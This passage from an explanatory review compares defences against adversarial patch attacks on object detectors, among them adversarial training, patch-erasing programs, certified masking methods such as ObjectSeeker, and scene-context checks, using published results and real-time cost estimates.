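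PBCAT lowered AP on ordinary photographs by less than one point. Li and colleagues ran Zhang and Wang's method without an adversarially trained backbone, so comparing it with AdvOD gives some idea of what the backbone contributes. The gap between the two is small for AdvPatch but 29 points for AdvTexture. The methods also differ in other ways, so the backbone may not account for the whole gap.

Training on patches alone gave an AP of 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly below the undefended detector. Adding the faint changes across the image raised this to 72.8, and choosing the squares by gradient raised it to 77.6. Larger training patches did not help against patterned clothes. In one comparison, doubling the patch's width cut the AP under AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6, perhaps because a large patch covers too much of the object for the model to learn from.

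The benefits also vary between detectors. FCOS, a one-stage detector, had an AP of 53.9 under AdvPatch with no defence, 29.9 with AdvOD and 58.0 with PBCAT. AdvOD's training against faint changes therefore made FCOS much more vulnerable to the patch. With PBCAT, DN-DETR, a transformer detector, had an AP of 56.8 under AdvCaT but only 16.8 under AdvTexture.

Most of these results are for detecting people. Across all 80 kinds of object in COCO, the PBCAT-trained Faster R-CNN had an AP of 37.8 when attacked with small patches, compared with 18.4 for the undefended one. The physical evidence is four videos of people in patterned clothes. The trained detector found them in most frames, but Li and colleagues give no detection rate.

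### Repeated rounds of attack and training

An attacker can compute new patches against a detector that has already been hardened. Bayer and colleagues studied this with YOLOv10. They computed a patch against the normal detector, trained the detector on images containing that patch, computed a new patch against the retrained detector, and repeated this for five rounds of training. They varied the number of new patches per round (one or three) and whether training also included the patches from earlier rounds.

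On clean images, AP for people fell only from 0.59 to 0.58 on the stricter measure, which averages over IoU thresholds. Replacing the patches with plain grey squares lowered the original detector's AP to 0.52. In the simplest version, with one new patch per round and no old ones, optimised patches lowered AP by a further 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16. Hardened detectors resisted the first patch better than the original detector did, but patches from later rounds did more damage on average.

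When each round of training used only three new patches, a detector did well against those patches but worse against them after the next round. Including all earlier patches solved this, but training still only partly restored the AP that the detectors had with grey squares.

Later patches can also be more effective against other detectors. Bayer and colleagues tested them on 21 YOLO models that had not been trained to resist patches. When the defended detector's training included all earlier patches, later patches tended to lower the YOLO models' AP further, though not in every round. When the training left out the old patches, this effect weakened after the second round. Computing a single patch took about three and a half hours, so the team could not run enough rounds to find out whether the attacker or the defender eventually gains the advantage.

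Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector efficiently. The evidence supports this for training on a small set of fixed patches. PBCAT changes its patches at every training step and starts from a robust backbone, which is much closer to the min-max objective. Nobody appears to have tested a PBCAT-trained detector over the same repeated rounds.

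### Finding and erasing patches

An operator can add a program that locates the patch, paints over it (often in black) and passes the cleaned image to the detector. This works with an existing detector, without retraining.

Zheng and colleagues compared nine such defences on 11 detectors. They used 13 attack methods to make 94 types of patch and applied each to test photographs, which produced 94,000 images. The table gives the AP for people, first as an average over the detectors and then as the lowest score for any attack on any detector:

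| Defence | What it looks for | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | Regions unlike ordinary images | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Regions that differ in meaning from their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Patches like those in its training data | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Abrupt changes in pixel values | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| AdYOLO | Patches like those in its training data | 63.1 | 26.6 |
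| SAC | Patches like those in its training data | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | Regions with unusually high entropy (disorder) | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | Regions that strongly over-activate the network | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Regions that a diffusion model finds unlikely | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The top three defences have almost the same average, but NutNet's worst case is about nine points better than the next best. A defence can also do harm, as when NutNet lowered YOLOv7's average AP under attack from 65.1 with no defence to 63.7.

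Zheng and colleagues found that locating patches more accurately does not always protect the detector better. NAPGuard marked patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. A defence may only need to cover part of a patch to disable it, while one that covers the whole patch and half the person can cause the detector to miss the person.

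One test used photographs of 30 types of printed patch, taken at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and in different light. PAD often mistook people for patches and did worse than several defences that it had beaten on digital images. All the defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, where the patches were also most visible.

Naturalistic patches are considered especially hard to remove. Earlier researchers attributed this to the patches having less fine, high-frequency detail. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in such detail between naturalistic patches and others. They suggest that the defences fail because their training data contained few similar images. SAC, for example, improved AP by only 0.2 points against one type of naturalistic patch and not at all against another.

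These natural-looking patches are also weak attacks, however. Undefended detectors kept an AP of 71 to 73 under them, compared with 34 to 44 under three types of more conspicuous patch, so a defence had less lost AP to recover. With PAD, AP was higher under the natural-looking patches (83 to 85) than under the conspicuous ones (68 to 74).

Retraining three of the defences on the new dataset raised AP by 15.1 points on average. SAC's score against AdvCloak, a patch absent from the training data, rose from 4.2 to 71.3, which accounts for about a fifth of the total improvement. AdYOLO's score against the same patch rose only from 18.3 to 22.4, so a broader training set does not guarantee protection against new patches.

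Most of these results come from patches computed against the detector alone. In adaptive tests by Zheng and colleagues, attacks easily bypassed SAC, but PAD stayed fairly robust. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's robustness to its use of the segmentation model SAM, whose complexity makes gradient-based attacks hard to optimise. DIFFender benefits from the randomness of its diffusion model. Both are weak reasons for confidence, because attackers might break these defences with better gradient approximations or more averaging.

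Jedi and Zmask have a sounder basis for their resistance. They look for properties that help a patch work, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. This fits Li and colleagues' results, in which Jedi has the highest AP of the erasing defences against the adaptive AdvPatch attack, at 64.4. SAC has an AP of 57.1, although Li and colleagues describe it in their text as the best of these defences against that attack.

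Neither helped against patterned clothes, where every erasing defence in the table above had an AP below 3. The pattern covers most of the person, so a program that painted over all of it would hide the person too.

### Defences with a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a particular result. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. For patch attacks, the limits are usually the number and size of the patches.

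*DetectorGuard* (2021) describes the first general framework of this kind for attacks that hide objects from a detector. It has three steps:

1. An ordinary detector returns its boxes.
2. A separate classifier marks every part of the image that seems to contain an object. Its design limits how far a small patch can influence the result.
3. The program compares the marks with the boxes. If a box accounts for every mark, it returns the detector's boxes. If not, it raises an alert.

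Suppose a patch hides the pedestrian from the detector. The classifier still marks the spot, but the detector has drawn no box there, so the program raises an alert. For a certified object, the proof guarantees that the system either detects the object or raises an alert. The alert gives no location or label, so a car would need a safe way to respond without them. The proof also does not rule out false alerts.

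*ObjectSeeker* (2022) describes a way to recover the hidden object. The program draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image and makes copies, each with everything on one side of a line masked out. It then runs an ordinary detector on every copy. If a mask covers the whole patch but leaves enough of the pedestrian visible, the detector can find the pedestrian in that copy.

As a simplified example, suppose the pedestrian reaches from row 100 of the image (the head) to row 200 (the feet). Someone has put a patch 20 rows high on the pedestrian, and there is a horizontal line every 20 rows:

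| Rows covered by the patch | Mask | Part of the pedestrian left | Does the detector find a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105–125 | Everything above row 140 | Lower 60 rows | Yes |
| 130–150 | Everything above row 160 | Lower 40 rows | No |
| 130–150 | Everything below row 120 | Upper 20 rows | No |
| 170–190 | Everything below row 160 | Upper 60 rows | Yes |

Both masks that cover the chest patch fail, so these lines do not protect the pedestrian. With a line every 10 rows, the program could mask everything above row 150 and leave the lower 50 rows visible, which might be enough to detect the pedestrian. Vertical lines could also help, for instance if the patch is on one side of the body.

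The proof relies on the fact that once a mask covers the whole patch, the masked image is the same whatever the patch looked like. A tester can therefore take a clean photograph and check, for every allowed patch position, whether the detector still finds the pedestrian under at least one mask that covers the patch. If it does for all positions, the pedestrian is certified, and no choice of colours in the patch can defeat every mask.

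The masked copies often produce several boxes for the same object, so ObjectSeeker has to remove duplicates. It uses a pruning rule that preserves the guarantee, because under ordinary non-maximum suppression a patch might create a high-scoring false box that causes the correct one to be deleted. However, the guaranteed box may cover only part of the pedestrian, since the mask may hide the rest.

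The defence uses the same set of masks whatever the patch's size or shape, but the certificate depends on both. Covering a larger patch takes a larger mask, which leaves less of the object visible. A nearby pedestrian is therefore easier to certify than a distant one whom the same patch would almost cover. The overall result is the share of objects that can be certified. If a tester can certify 30 of 100 pedestrians against one patch of a given size, no such patch can hide those 30. The other 70 have no guarantee, though many might survive a real attack.

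Both proofs cover only hiding attacks. ObjectSeeker might even make appearing attacks easier, because the attacker has many masked copies in which to create a false box.

ObjectSeeker also requires a lot of computation. Zheng and colleagues ran it with 30 lines. If that means 30 in each direction, with a mask on either side of every line, the detector has to process 120 masked copies of each image. An attacker with two patches could put one on the head and one on the legs. Removing both might take two masks at once, and 120 masks can be combined into 7,140 pairs or 280,840 sets of three.

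Zheng and colleagues compared both certified defences with the erasing ones. With one patch from an attack called T-SEA, YOLOv3 had an AP of 32.2 undefended, 68.5 with DetectorGuard, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet. T-SEA's patches target only the detector, so an attacker who adapts to NutNet might lower its score. ObjectSeeker's 69.2 is not a certified score, because it includes objects that were still detected under this attack but had no proof of robustness.

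Median smoothing, which Chiang, Curry and colleagues introduced in *Detection as Regression* (2020), covers small changes to any number of pixels. The program adds random noise to the image many times, runs the detector on each copy, and takes the median of each box coordinate. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's change has a total size of at most ε (the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes), the median cannot leave the range between two percentiles of the results for the original image:

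lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is half of σ, the percentiles are the 31st and the 69th. If the 31st percentile for the left edge of the pedestrian's box is 396 pixels and the 69th is 405, no change to the image of size ε or less can move the median position outside that range.

Median smoothing does not help against patches. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit on the size of a change in the example is 0.125. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels that changes all three colour values by 0.5 has a size of about 43, hundreds of times too large. Li and colleagues left certified methods out of their comparison because these work only for tiny changes and are slow. The first reason applies to median smoothing but not to *ObjectSeeker* or *DetectorGuard*, which allow any change within the patch.

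### Checking whether the scene makes sense

SCENE-BERT, built by Yin and colleagues, detects attacks by looking for objects that don't fit the scene. For example, a detector that reports a refrigerator in the middle of a junction is probably wrong, whatever the pixels look like. SCENE-BERT uses only the list of objects that a detector returns, so it works with any detector.

The program divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid and turns each object into a "word" made of its label and grid cell, such as "car, bottom centre". COCO's 80 labels give 720 possible words. A small language model learns from correctly labelled photographs which words occur together. To check a new image, the program hides each word in turn, and the model estimates how likely that word is, given the others. The lowest estimate is the image's score.

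If an attack changes the stop sign at the junction into a refrigerator, the model might give "car" 0.30, "pedestrian" 0.25 and "refrigerator" 0.001. The image's score would be 0.001, so a threshold of 0.01 would flag it. If the attack instead changed the sign into a traffic light, and the model gave "traffic light" 0.12, the image would pass.

Yin and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random attacked image has a worse score than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for Faster R-CNN:

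| Dataset | Mislabelling | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (2.3 objects per image) | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| COCO (7.7 objects per image) | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

Hiding attacks are the main weakness. If the pedestrian disappears, the remaining car and stop sign do not look odd. The more objects an image contains, the less one missing object matters. SCEME, an older method by the same group, uses the features inside Faster R-CNN and reached 0.95 for hiding attacks on PASCAL VOC, but it does not work with one-stage detectors and must examine hundreds of proposals per image.

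Yin and colleagues accept that their check cannot catch plausible swaps, such as a bus labelled as a car, and argue that these do less harm. The argument is reasonable for a bus, which a vehicle would avoid under either label, but less convincing for pedestrians hidden from the detector, where the harm is great and the check performs close to chance.

False alarms would be a problem on video. If a threshold wrongly flagged 5% of clean frames, a camera running at 30 frames per second would produce 5,400 false alarms an hour. An operator could wait for several flagged frames in a row, but an unusual real scene, such as a refrigerator on the back of a lorry, could still cause a false alarm because it would be unusual in every frame.

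Yang, Kerce and Fekri (2022), in *LOGICDEF*, also used relations and tried to correct the label as well as flag it. Their program learns rules from scene graphs, for example that something with a door that stands on tracks is a train. It then combines these rules with the output of an image classifier:

new score of a class ∝ classifier's probability × exp(π · Σ λ_j R_j)

R_j is 1 if rule j supports the class and 0 if not, λ_j is the rule's confidence, and π sets the weight of the rules. Yang and colleagues chose π = 20. If a patch makes the classifier give "cat" 0.90 and "train" 0.01, a single rule for "train" with a confidence of 0.9 multiplies the 0.01 by e¹⁸ (about 66 million), so the rule decides the label almost alone. To prevent absurd results, the program considers only the 15 classes that look most similar to the object.

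The classifier's accuracy without an attack was 36.1% on a difficult set of 150 classes. Under attack, the rules brought it to 34.9% when the program had the correct relations, and to 31.6% when a scene-graph model supplied them. But the test used correct boxes and attacked one object at a time, and Yang and colleagues assumed that nobody was targeting the scene graph. Because the rules have so much weight, an attacker who could plant a false relation might use the defence to change a label.

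### Attacks that keep the layout plausible

*GLOW* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) designs attacks to pass context checks. To make a detector report a traffic light, for example, it first chooses an existing object whose size and position would suit one. It then searches ordinary photographs that contain traffic lights for the one with the most similar layout, and gives each remaining object the label of its counterpart in that photograph. Finally, the TOG attack alters the pixels so that the detector returns all the chosen labels.

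In one test on COCO, the attacker chose the object and a target label that was unusual for the scene, and could change pixel values by up to 30 out of 255. In 85% of cases with full access to the detector, GLOW both changed the label and passed a simple check of which objects occur together. TOG alone did so in 64% of cases. Giving every object in the image the target label succeeded in 89%, which shows how weak the check is.

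Bao and colleagues used a stricter check that compares the overall layout with real photographs. Only 20% of GLOW's attacks passed both checks, compared with 11% of TOG's. When the attacks were transferred to other detectors, GLOW's figures fell to 21% for the simple check and 2% for the stricter one. In a separate test where the attacker specified only a label, people judged GLOW's results better than TOG's in 78% of comparisons.

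These results show that an attacker can get past checks on co-occurrence, but checks on layout may still work. The researchers used their own measures and did not test GLOW against SCENE-BERT. All the attacks were digital and altered the whole image. An attack with a printed patch would be harder, since the patch would have to make the detector mislabel several other objects while the camera moved.

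### What an operator could run in real time

At 30 frames per second, a system has 33 milliseconds for each frame. The defences differ greatly in how much of that time they need:

| Defence | Extra work per frame | Cost without an attack | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PBCAT) | None | AP for people falls from 96.2 to 95.4 | Uneven protection across detectors and attacks |
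| Erasing patches | From a fast extra model (SAC, NutNet) to about 30 seconds (PAD) | AP unchanged with SAC, 3.9 points lower with Jedi | Patterned clothes and adaptive patches |
| Certified masking (ObjectSeeker) | Possibly 120 runs of the detector | Extra boxes to remove | No protection outside the stated limits |
| Context check (SCENE-BERT) | One prediction by a small model per object | False alarms | Hidden objects and plausible swaps |

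PAD is too slow for a moving car, because a camera running at 30 frames per second would record 900 frames in the 30 seconds PAD takes. ObjectSeeker is also too slow for most live video. If one run of the detector takes 5 milliseconds, ObjectSeeker's 120 runs take 0.6 seconds, unless the operator has enough hardware to do them in parallel. ObjectSeeker would suit a system that can spend longer on each picture, such as a gate camera that checks one still image per vehicle.

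Adversarial training is the obvious starting point for live video because all the extra computation happens before deployment. Operators using Faster R-CNN or a similar detector can use an existing robust backbone. Those using a YOLO model would first have to train one, and in the meantime could add a fast program that erases patches, such as NutNet, preferably after testing it on a wide range of patches. A context check adds little computation and might catch some false objects, but its alarms should not trigger braking by themselves.

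The protection from combined defences is not the sum of their published scores. An attacker can include a term for each defence in one loss and search for a patch that evades them all, so the operator needs to test the complete system against adaptive attacks. Erasing can also interfere with the context check. If the eraser paints over a real stop sign, the remaining objects may look normal, and the check would have nothing to flag.
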